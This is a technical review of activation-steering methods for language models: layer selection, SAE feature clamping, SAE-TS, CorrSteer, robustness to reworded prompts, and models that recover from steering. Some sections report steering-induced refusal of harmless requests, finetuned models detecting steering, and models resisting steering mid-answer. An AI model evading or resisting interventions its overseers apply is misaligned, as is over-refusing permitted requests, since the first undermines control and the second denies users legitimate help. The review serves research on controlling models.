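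In one example, the model's answer fitted the trait but its explanation did not. For the trait of subscribing to Christianity, Llama had to respond to the statement "I do not believe in God or follow the tenets of any religion". Greedy selection raised the probability of "No", the answer matching the trait, from 15% to 73%. In its explanation, however, the model wrote that it was an AI, neutral towards all religions and without personal beliefs.

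Nelwan and Wicaksono limit their conclusions to the model's choice of answer. They used one benchmark and one prompt template per model, and tested no open-ended tasks. No human checked the judge's ratings. The stopping rule tracks the probability of "Yes" or "No", so it would need a different signal on ordinary text, which has no such answer.

### The total push

Adding layers also makes steering stronger, so a three-layer method may beat a single-layer one for that reason alone. This does not explain the ranker's lead over LayerNavigator on answers, because both steered three layers with α = 1.

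How much stronger the steering becomes depends on the angles between the vectors. Suppose K vectors all have length 1, the average cosine between them is c, and the layers in between leave each push unchanged. Together they add a vector of length

√(K + cK(K − 1))

In Llama's middle layers c is about 0.65, so three layers at α = 1 give a total push of 2.6 and five layers give 4.2. Nelwan and Wicaksono's alternative, α = 1/√K, would keep the total at 1 if the vectors were at right angles. With c = 0.65, the total still grows, but more slowly, reaching 1.5 for three layers and 1.9 for five.

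Steering too many layers at full strength seriously degraded Llama's performance. One fixed set contained the layers with the largest average lifts when steered individually. Steering four of these layers at α = 1 lowered the probability of the matching answer by 4 points on average and raised perplexity by 143. With α = 1/√K, the same method raised the probability by 10 points and perplexity by only 3.

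The same fixed sets also made some correct answers wrong. Across 2,400 test cases, with both models and both settings of α, steering one layer reversed 12 correct answers. Steering five layers reversed 249, more than the 228 wrong answers it corrected. Most of the probability stayed on "Yes" and "No", so the model was still answering in the right format. The set pushed the answers to all questions in the same direction, which helped when the matching answer was "Yes" and did harm when it was "No".

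The total steering strength that is safe across layers depends on the model. Steering all 32 layers of Llama at α = 1 lowered the probability of the matching answer by 12 to 32 points, depending on the trait, and one explanation consisted only of exclamation marks. Steering them at α = 1/√32, or about 0.18, raised the probability by 8 to 12 points. In Aya, neither setting changed the average for any trait by much more than a point.

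The stopping rule limits the total push only indirectly, because it checks the answer but not the fluency of the text that follows. It helped most with the trait "desire to create allies" in Llama, where α = 1 caused 97% of the study's severe fluency failures. Compared with always using three layers, the rule cut the average rise in perplexity for this trait from 45 to 20, but it also reduced the lift from 15.9 to 10.6 points. On the other five traits in Llama, perplexity was slightly higher with the rule than without it.

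Choosing layers also usually failed to change the answer when the unsteered model strongly favoured the wrong one. Nelwan and Wicaksono identified 206 such test cases, and in 155 of them none of the selectors they tried changed the answer, including the exhaustive search. They did not search over layers and strengths together, so a different α might have changed some of these answers.

A more direct way to control the total is to check at each layer whether more steering is needed. *RAPTOR* (2026) works through the layers in order and uses a probe at each one to estimate the probability that the behaviour is present. It skips layers whose probes fall below a minimum accuracy and steers at the others only when the estimate is below a target. The user sets both thresholds. With a target of 90%, for example, it would steer at layer 12 if the estimate there were 60%, but not at layer 13 if the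 estimate there were 93%. In-Distribution Steering, by Vogels and colleagues, also adjusts the strength at each layer, but it does not stop once the behaviour is present. CLAS trains the strengths at all layers together, so that each one can adjust to the others.

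## Choosing sparse autoencoder features and how strongly to steer them

Most of the steering vectors described so far came from examples of the behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides directions without such examples. It is a network that learns to express a model's activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so choosing a feature also determines the layer. The user still has to find a feature that produces the behaviour and a suitable strength.

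### Adding a feature and clamping it

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from those values:

h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here zᵢ is the value of feature i, dᵢ is its direction, b is a constant and e is the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Training penalises a large e and many non-zero feature values. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B has about 65,000 features, of which about 72 are active on a typical token. The features have no labels, so researchers usually name them by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

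The simplest way to steer with feature i is to add αdᵢ to the activation, as in fixed steering. Clamping instead sets the feature to a chosen value c, whatever its value was before. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use, everything else in the sum stays the same, so clamping amounts to

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

If a feature's value is 0 on one token and 3 on the next, adding 8 gives 8 and 11, while clamping it to 8 gives 8 on both. Clamping therefore resembles the rules that set a token's projection, except that the encoder measures how strongly the feature is present.

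### The Eiffel Tower Llama

In May 2024, Anthropic briefly released Golden Gate Claude, a chatbot that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because Anthropic had clamped one of its SAE features. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tried to reproduce the effect in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using an Eiffel Tower feature at layer 15 of 32.

Activations at that layer have a length of about 15. Steering at strengths below 5 had almost no effect. At strengths between 5 and 10, the model began to mention the tower, but it became much less fluent and followed the user's request much less closely. At higher strengths, it produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best strength was 8.5, a little over half the typical length of an activation.

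Even within this range, the right strength depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but the model clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre graded the answers as AxBench does. Another language model scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. On 400 prompts, steering at strength 8.5 averaged 0.44 out of 2, while a system prompt asking for a reference to the tower averaged 1.67.

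Clamping the feature at 8.5 made the model mention the tower more often than adding it at 8.5 did, without lowering the other two grades. This may be because clamping counteracts other features that suppress the concept, but the experiment did not test this. AxBench found adding more effective in Gemma models, so the better choice may depend on the model or the concept.

Steering with eight Eiffel Tower features in four layers, with strengths chosen by a search, scored only slightly higher than clamping one feature. The features may have been redundant, since at least two responded to many of the same texts.

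Half the length of an activation is a reasonable strength at which to start a sweep, but that figure comes from one feature in one model. Anthropic had reported using 5 to 10 times a feature's highest observed value, which for this feature would be about 24 to 48, far into the range where Llama's text broke down.

### SAE-TS: building a vector from measured effects

A feature's label can also be a poor guide to what steering with the feature will do. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma-2-2B that is active on months following a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years, which usually come after the month.

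Their method, SAE-targeted steering (SAE-TS), uses the SAE to measure the effects of steering and then builds a new vector from the measurements. It works as follows:

1. Add a steering vector at layer 12 and let the model write many short texts.
2. Run these texts, and others written without steering, back through the model and record the SAE's feature values at layer 12.
3. Subtract the unsteered averages from the steered ones. The result, y, lists how much the vector raised or lowered each of the 16,384 features in the text.
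4. Repeat this for 50,000 different vectors, taken from a larger SAE at the same layer.
5. Fit a linear map that predicts the effects from the vector.

If x is a steering vector of length 1, the map is

ŷ = xM + b

M has one column for each feature. Column Mⱼ is the direction that raises feature j most, according to the map, and b contains the effects that the map predicts whichever vector is added. To steer towards feature j, SAE-TS uses

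s = Mⱼ/‖Mⱼ‖ − λ · Mb/‖Mb‖

and rescales s to length 1. The first term raises the target. The product Mb is a direction that would reproduce the general effects in b, so the second term subtracts it. Chalnev and colleagues set λ to 1 throughout.

The tests of SAE-TS covered nine topics and had Gemma-2-2B continue the words "I think" for 32 tokens. A language model graded the texts for topic and coherence, and the score is the product of the two grades, from 0 to 1. The table gives the score at the best strength for each method and topic.

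| Topic | SAE feature added directly | CAA | Pseudoinverse | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Weddings | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| Anger | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Christianity | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| Average of all nine | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

SAE-TS won on seven topics, though London accounts for a good part of its lead. Without London, SAE-TS averages 0.34 and CAA 0.24. In the larger Gemma-2-9B, SAE-TS averaged 0.34 and CAA 0.25, but CAA did better on four topics and tied on a fifth.

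Some of the advantage may also come from the grader. As the strength rose, the coherence score of texts steered with SAE-TS first increased from 0.64 to 0.71, which would mean that steering improved the writing. Chalnev and colleagues traced the increase to the second term of the formula. Steering with that term alone put a proper noun in almost every text, and the grader may simply prefer texts with proper nouns.

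### Why the pseudoinverse did worse

The pseudoinverse column gives results for a more obvious way to use the map, which is to solve for the vector whose predicted effects come closest to raising feature j by 1 and leaving every other feature unchanged. SAE-TS doesn't require this, because its first term ignores all the other features. The pseudoinverse scored lower than SAE-TS on every topic.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the column for "wedding" is (1, 0) and the column for "marriage" is (0.9, 0.3). Steering along (1, 0) raises the first feature by 1 and the second by 0.9. To raise "wedding" by 1 without changing "marriage", we would need the vector (1, −3). Most of that vector's length serves to cancel the increase in "marriage", so when scaled to length 1 it raises "wedding" by only 0.32. Errors in the fitted columns would also have a larger effect. For most purposes we wouldn't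 want this suppression anyway, because text about weddings should mention marriage.

Chalnev and colleagues say SAE-TS avoids unwanted side effects largely because of how they set the strength when collecting the data. For each of the 50,000 vectors, they chose the α that raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. A vector that disturbs many features reaches this limit at a low strength. Suppose two vectors raise the target equally per unit of strength, but one reaches the limit at 100 and the other, which disturbs the text more, at 20. The first vector's measured effect on the target is then five times as large. The fit treats both vectors as having length 1, so it favours directions that raise the target without much damage.

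The cross-entropy limit is also an automatic strength rule, but in the comparison above, the final strength for every method was the one that scored best in a sweep, so users of SAE-TS still need a sweep. Collecting the effects of 50,000 vectors also takes a lot of compute, although one set of measurements at a layer can be used for every feature of that SAE.

### Input features and output features

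*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes a way to avoid features like the months feature with less computation. It distinguishes input features, which detect something in the input text, from output features, which change the text the model generates.

For each feature, they convert its direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, as if it were the model's final activation, and list the top 20 tokens. The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly which are on this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature strongly while the model reads "In my experience," and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute

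(1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity without steering. This takes about one run of the model per feature.

A feature for the word "primary" at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Amplifying it moderately did little, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" at layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced a readable sentence about a girl with messy hair.

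Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores, and those in the last third mostly had high output scores. About 60% of features had output scores below 0.01. Removing them raised the average number of listed tokens in each steered text by about 0.4, from a baseline between 0.5 and 0.6. Filtering also helped among the later layers alone, so the improvement doesn't come only from choosing a good depth.

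*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) provides more recent evidence that activations are a poor basis for choosing features. In that paper, features selected by an activation-based coefficient had steering effects of the opposite sign in 21% to 50% of cases.

### The AxBench results

SAE steering ranked near the bottom in AxBench, which Wu and colleagues published in January 2025. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B with and without their filter. The table shows scores out of 2 at two layers, with the original AxBench results in the first five rows.

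| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| ReFT (low-rank version) | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| LoRA | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SAE | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, repeated without the filter | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

The final scores are about three times the original ones, but the filter accounts for only part of the gain. Repeating the test without the filter produced about 30% of the total gain at layer 20 and 75% at layer 31, perhaps because the instructions differed or the grader is unstable.

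The filter also makes the task easier. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, and the filter drops pairs with low output scores without finding better features for those concepts, so the last row averages over fewer concepts than the others. It shows that SAE steering can approach LoRA when a suitable feature exists, but not how many concepts have one.

Jørgensen and Hansen also criticize the original test for using a single strength for all features. They chose among 20 strengths for each feature, and replaced machine-written feature labels with tags that people had attached to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. SAE steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting. Because they changed the labels, features and strengths together, the result doesn't show how much the separate strengths contributed.

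### CorrSteer: strength from successful outputs

A sweep for every feature is slow, so Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, calculate the strength directly. They let the model answer a set of questions, mark each answer as right or wrong, and record every feature's value while the model writes. The feature whose value correlates best with success at each layer becomes the steering feature for that layer. Its strength is its average value over the n successful answers:

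c = (1/n) Σ z

If a feature has values of 0, 2 and 4 on three correct answers, CorrSteer sets its strength to 2. It adds this amount to the feature's value at every generated token, so a value of 2 becomes 4. Among 16 features that *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) lists for Llama-3.1 8B, strengths range from 0.34 at layer 16 to 1.12 at layer 28.

These strengths are small compared with the 8.5 used in the Eiffel Tower experiment, which was almost twice that feature's highest observed value. CorrSteer acts at many layers at once, and it strengthens something the model already does when it succeeds. The formula can't give a strength for a behaviour that never appears in the model's own answers.

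CorrSteer raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on MMLU from 52.2% to 55.5%, about the same as fine-tuning. Of the answers it changed, 21% went from right to wrong, compared with 41% for fine-tuning. Much of the gain came from answering in the right format. In one run, CorrSteer scored 56.3%, while forcing the unsteered model to choose one of the four answer letters gave 55.4%.

The refusal rate on harmful requests rose from 47% to 74%, averaged over five runs. In one run, Cho and colleagues also multiplied the automatic strengths by a common factor, which directly tests the formula.

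| Factor | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no steering) | 46.4% | 2.4% | 52.2% |
| 0.5 | 54.6% | 9.5% | 52.3% |
| 1 (automatic) | 60.4% | 21.9% | 52.0% |
| 1.5 | 60.4% | 36.7% | 51.4% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 6.5% | 49.9% |

They consider a factor of 1 the best compromise. It is clearly better than 1.5, but it increases refusals of harmless requests (by 19.5 points) more than refusals of harmful ones (by 14 points). A factor of 0.5 keeps more than half of the increase in harmful-request refusals with about a third of the increase in harmless-request refusals, and many users would therefore prefer it. At twice the automatic strength, the model broke down. The formula gives a usable strength here without a sweep, but the user must still decide how many refusals of harmless requests to accept.

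CorrSteer's results also depend on how it combines a feature's values across the many tokens in each answer. Taking the maximum worked for refusal, but taking the average reduced refusals of harmful requests to zero. For long maths solutions, the maximum gave strengths that were too large, so Cho and colleagues used the average. Even so, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 54% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 24 points between runs. They suggest that different steps of a solution need different steering.

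### Changing the strength after training

In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, the same researchers (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) address this by choosing a new feature at every token. They train a small network to read the activation at one layer and pick a single SAE feature to amplify, and they reward choices that lead to correct final answers. The strength stays fixed and again comes from averages over correct training examples.

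On GSM8K, this raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy from 54.6% to 55.7%. They then kept the trained network and replaced the fixed strength with three rules that set it for each token.

| Strength | GSM8K accuracy | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 55.7% | 49.8% |
| Scaled by the activation's length | 41.4% | 45.0% |
| Scaled by the feature's activation | 40.3% | 41.8% |
| Set by a second network's estimate of success | 41.5% | 43.9% |

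Their explanation is that the network had learned which features work at the fixed strength. A feature that helps at one strength may do nothing at half that strength and ruin the sentence at double. If they are right, the experiment is a reason not to change the strength after choosing the features, but it isn't evidence against strengths that vary by token in general. CLAS, for example, learns its strengths with the directions already in place. A fair test would require retraining the network with each strength rule active.

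The size of the drop on GSM8K is also uncertain. Another test in the paper, using features trained on MMLU, implies an unsteered GSM8K accuracy of 41.3%, far below the 54.6% in the main results. The paper attributes the lower baseline to the layer, but an unsteered model has no steering layer, so the two tests probably ran under different conditions. The three per-token results are all within about a point of the lower baseline. If they ran under the same conditions as the MMLU-feature test, the new strengths may have barely changed GSM8K accuracy instead of lowering it by 14 points.

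### Predicting strength and side effects before steering

Both methods by Cho and colleagues need answers that can be graded. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) look in the SAE itself for information about the right strength. For each of several hundred features related to refusal, they found the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by 10 points. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, this strength was 2 for 23 features, 3 for 39 and 5 for 25, while 12 features didn't produce a 10-point increase even at a strength of 20.

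Features whose directions lie close to those of other features tended to need less strength. This makes sense if the neighbours also promote refusal, because steering one feature then partly activates the others. The rank correlation between this crowding and the required strength was strongest in Gemma-2-9B, at −0.55, and only about −0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B. Crowding could roughly rank features by the strength they needed but could not predict that strength, so a sweep over strengths is still necessary, though crowding may shorten it.

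The same overlap can cause side effects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measured two of them for 300 features in each of four models. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the next-token logits in the same direction across texts. Collateral is the number of other features that change noticeably at a later layer, divided by the size of the effect on the logits.

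Duan then trained a simple regression to predict both from properties available before steering, such as crowding, how often features are active together and how strongly the feature's direction affects the logits. The regression ranked features that were not in its training data, and the table compares those it rated clean with those it rated messy. High stability and low collateral are better.

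| Model | Strongest single predictor of collateral or stability | Stability, clean / messy | Collateral, clean / messy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Crowding | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | Direct effect on logits | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Length of the encoder's vector | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct effect on logits | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 |

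Only GPT-2 improved on both measures. The differences in collateral for Pythia and in stability for Gemma and Llama could be due to chance. Gemma's reduction in collateral was statistically clear but tiny. When Duan used an SAE with four times as many features on the same Llama model, stability improved instead of collateral. Users therefore have to refit the regression for each model and SAE, on features whose side effects have already been measured by steering.

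In GPT-2, crowded features caused more collateral, so a feature that needs little strength may not be clean. The main tests used a single strength, α = 1, and changed only the last token of each text. When Duan doubled the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral weakened, so a feature rated clean at α = 1 still needs checking at the strength that will be used.

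## Tests with altered prompts and models that recover from steering

Most results so far come from test prompts that resemble those used to build the vector and choose its settings, but real users make typos and phrase the same question in many ways. In June 2026, Le and Le measured how much small changes in wording weaken steering. Another 2026 study found that a large model sometimes returns to the user's question while steering is still pushing it towards another topic.

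### Rewording the question

Le and Le used yes/no questions about six personas, including conscientiousness and a desire to build alliances. For each persona, they built steering vectors from 800 questions and tested them on 100 others. They tried four kinds of steering:

- a difference of means
- the direction along which the activations vary most (PCA)
- the direction of a trained classifier (ITI)
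- ODESteer, which moves the activation in ten small steps and recomputes the direction at each one

The five models had between 1.5 and 30 billion parameters. LayerNavigator picked one layer for each vector, and the three methods that add a vector used α = 1.

Three programs then altered the test questions by replacing words or changing letters, keeping the meaning similar. They searched for the changes that most lowered the probability of the target answer, and stopped once that probability fell below 30%. The results therefore reflect unusually harmful changes rather than typical typos.

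Le and Le define the effect of steering as how much it raises the target answer's logit relative to the other answer's. Directional robustness is the share of altered questions on which this effect is still positive. Strength reduction is the share on which it is smaller than on the original question. If the effect falls from 1.5 on the original question to 0.4 on the altered one, steering still pushes toward the target answer, but more weakly.

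In Qwen3-14B, directional robustness for the PCA vector on self-improvement fell from 74% to 10%. The paper's abstract gives this as a fall of "up to 64%", but the unit is percentage points. Robustness for the difference-of-means vector on alliance building fell by a similar amount in the same model, from 93% to 28%. The table summarises the full results, which cover 24 combinations of persona and steering method for each model.

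| Model | Combinations where directional robustness fell by 30 points or more | Average strength reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5 | 47% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 57% |

Le and Le's conclusion that steering weakened on nearly every steerable input fits Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-14B. In Qwen3-4B, however, steering weakened on only about half the questions, as would be expected if its effect had changed at random.

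In many combinations, directional robustness was about 50% both before and after the changes, so steering had no consistent effect in either case. The small falls in some models therefore don't show that steering was robust there. The strength may have been too low, since the PCA and ITI vectors have length 1 and α = 1 adds the same small amount at every layer. A bias towards "Yes" or "No" would also give about 50%.

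The paper also reports that the probability of the target answer fell to around 25% or lower in nearly every setting. This is weaker evidence, because the search was designed to push that probability below 30%. The unsteered models gave the target answer a probability of 56% to 94% on the original questions, so the rewording may have changed the models' unsteered preference more than it weakened steering. Running the same search on unsteered models would have separated these two effects, but Le and Le did not do this.

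Less targeted changes usually do less damage. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose a strength for each vector on separate data and kept it fixed while they changed the prompts. They report results for two kinds of vector, two behaviours and four models. Adding a role description or reframing the question changed the average probability of the target answer by −15 to +13 points, with a mean of about −2. Converting the question into an encoded format lowered that probability by 20 points on average, to about the 50% expected from guessing. The models may have been unable to read the encoded questions, so this drop is weak evidence about steering itself.

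### How far the selected layer moves

Le and Le also altered the training questions, rebuilt the vectors and ran LayerNavigator again. Its chosen layer moved by a median of about four positions, and by ten or more in 27 of the 120 combinations. The abstract gives a maximum of 17, but the paper's tables contain average shifts of 20 and 21. The choice of layer was least stable for PCA vectors, with a median shift of 12.

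A small change in scores can cause a large shift in the chosen layer. If layer 10 scores 2.00 and layer 30 scores 1.98, a slight change in the training questions can put layer 30 ahead and move the choice by 20 layers. The new layer may work almost as well as the old one.

Le and Le checked whether the choices got worse by comparing them with the best layer from a full sweep. With difference-of-means vectors in Qwen3-14B, LayerNavigator's choice was at most 4 layers from the best one on the original questions, but 6 to 17 layers away on the altered ones. In Qwen3-4B, the distance stayed the same or shrank for five of the six personas. These distances don't measure how much control was lost, because steering may work about equally badly at many layers when the questions are altered.

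Building the vectors from altered questions partly restored the steering effect of PCA and difference of means in the larger models, mostly without harming results on the original questions. It helped ITI less and ODESteer hardly at all, even though ODESteer adapts to each activation. LayerNavigator often missed the best layer for the new vectors, so relying on it would lose some of the benefit.

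LayerNavigator chooses a layer once, using training data, so a typo in a user's prompt can't change the choice, but the wording of the training questions may have determined it. A selector like W2S chooses a layer for each prompt, so it can also fail when a prompt is reworded. Its prediction may change when the best layer hasn't, or the best layer may change while the prediction stays the same.

Le and Le did not test W2S, gates, projection rules or CLAS. The other studies used different kinds of change, or none:

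- W2S kept an advantage over a fixed layer when Gadgil and colleagues added instructions around the original questions.
- The jointly trained gates of Gurgurov and colleagues still worked in languages absent from their training.
- CAST failed on maths problems unlike its training prompts.
- Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on new prompts from the same datasets as its training examples.

CLAS would be particularly useful to test with reworded prompts, because it fits so many numbers to only ten completions that its steering strengths could depend on incidental features of the wording.

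### Returning to the question during an answer

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, studied a different failure, in which steering works at first and then loses its effect. They asked five models 38 practical questions, such as how to organise a closet, while adding an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. They set each feature's strength so that the model's first attempts to answer would average about 30 out of 100 for relevance.

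In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while being steered with a feature for body positions. It first wrote about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, though the second still referred irrelevantly to Snell's law, from optics.

Another language model graded the answers and counted a new attempt only when the steered model explicitly said it was starting again. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers and improved on its first attempt in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, recovered in less than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of the 7,892 answers contained a restart.

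The effect doesn't depend on SAE features. With directions taken from the activations on random Wikipedia articles, Llama-3.3-70B recovered in 3.6% of 278 answers.

#### Why the model restarts

The model may restart because it detects the artificial change in its activations. A simpler explanation is that it reads its own irrelevant text and corrects it. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered Llama-3.3-70B the beginning of an off-topic answer and let it continue. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% for the steered model on the same questions. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. Off-topic text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful restart less likely.

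They then asked why the model stays on topic after restarting. For 447 recoveries, they compared the relevance of three steered texts:

| Text | Relevance score |
|---|---|
| Steered from the start | 8.7 |
| Steered after an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage accounts for about half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from some internal process that resists steering. Selection could also contribute, because an answer counts as a recovery only if the later attempt scores higher. The texts in the third row were therefore selected for success, while those in the second row were not.

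#### The features involved

McKenzie and colleagues found 26 SAE features that behave differently when an answer matches its question than when it belongs to another question. Setting all 26 to zero lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%.

This is good evidence that the 26 features contribute to recovery, but most recoveries happened without them. The features also don't simply detect irrelevant text, since about half are equally or less active on it. On 20 new questions, removing the features lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only about three recoveries in roughly 240 answers.

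*Steering Awareness* (2025) gives another reason to treat detection and resistance separately. It reports that finetuned models could detect up to 95.5% of steering vectors for concepts absent from their training, with no false alarms on unsteered text. Yet these models were 4 to 25 points easier to steer on a test of factual questions.

### Consequences for strength rules

Recovery is a problem for any rule that measures the effect of steering once and assumes it will last. The KL limit of Zhao and colleagues, for example, sets the strength before the model starts writing. If the model restarts 200 tokens later, the same steering acts on different text and may have a different effect.

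A rule that recalculates the strength at every token could respond to a restart. A projection floor, for example, might push harder once the text returns to the question, because the projection onto the unwanted topic would fall. McKenzie and colleagues kept the strength constant throughout each answer, so we don't know whether a stronger push would prevent the recovery or just ruin the text. Their tests of different constant strengths suggest that the margin between these two outcomes is narrow. Recoveries were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, since weaker steering left less to recover from and stronger steering led to repetition.

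A rate of 3.8% is too low to change the average effect of steering much. It matters more if steering is meant to enforce a safety rule in every answer, since even rare failures add up over many users.

The study doesn't give a rate for that use. McKenzie and colleagues chose concrete topics that clashed with the question. They excluded abstract features, such as one for politely rejecting a request, because models rarely recognise the effects of such features as abnormal. They also chose the steering layer in Llama-3.3-70B after seeing that it gave clearer recoveries. These choices of feature and layer probably raised the measured rate, while counting only explicit restarts lowered it by leaving out gradual returns to the topic.

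The recovery rate also depends on the prompt. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, the rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. Anyone who steers a model should therefore test the strength again after changing the system prompt, particularly if the new prompt tells the model to stay on topic or check its work.

### What better tuning could repair

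Some of these failures have simple remedies. If a vector is too short to have an effect, a sweep can find a larger α. Adding reworded questions to the training and validation data can improve the vector and expose a layer choice that depends on particular phrasing. However, Le and Le's results suggest this will only partly solve the problem.

Tuning the strength can't correct a vector that points in the wrong direction for some inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examined the individual activation differences that CAA averages. The lengths of these differences clustered around a single value in every dataset, so the strength needed was fairly predictable. Steering was unreliable mainly because the differences pointed in inconsistent directions.

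Inputs that move the wrong way need another vector, another layer or no steering. The alignment between the individual differences and the vector predicts how well the vector will steer, so it is worth checking before running a sweep. LayerNavigator's consistency score also measures this alignment.

Changing the steering strength α may make restarts rarer, but a badly chosen α doesn't cause the tendency to restart, because an unsteered model also restarts after reading irrelevant text. Steering towards something compatible with the user's question would give the model less to correct.
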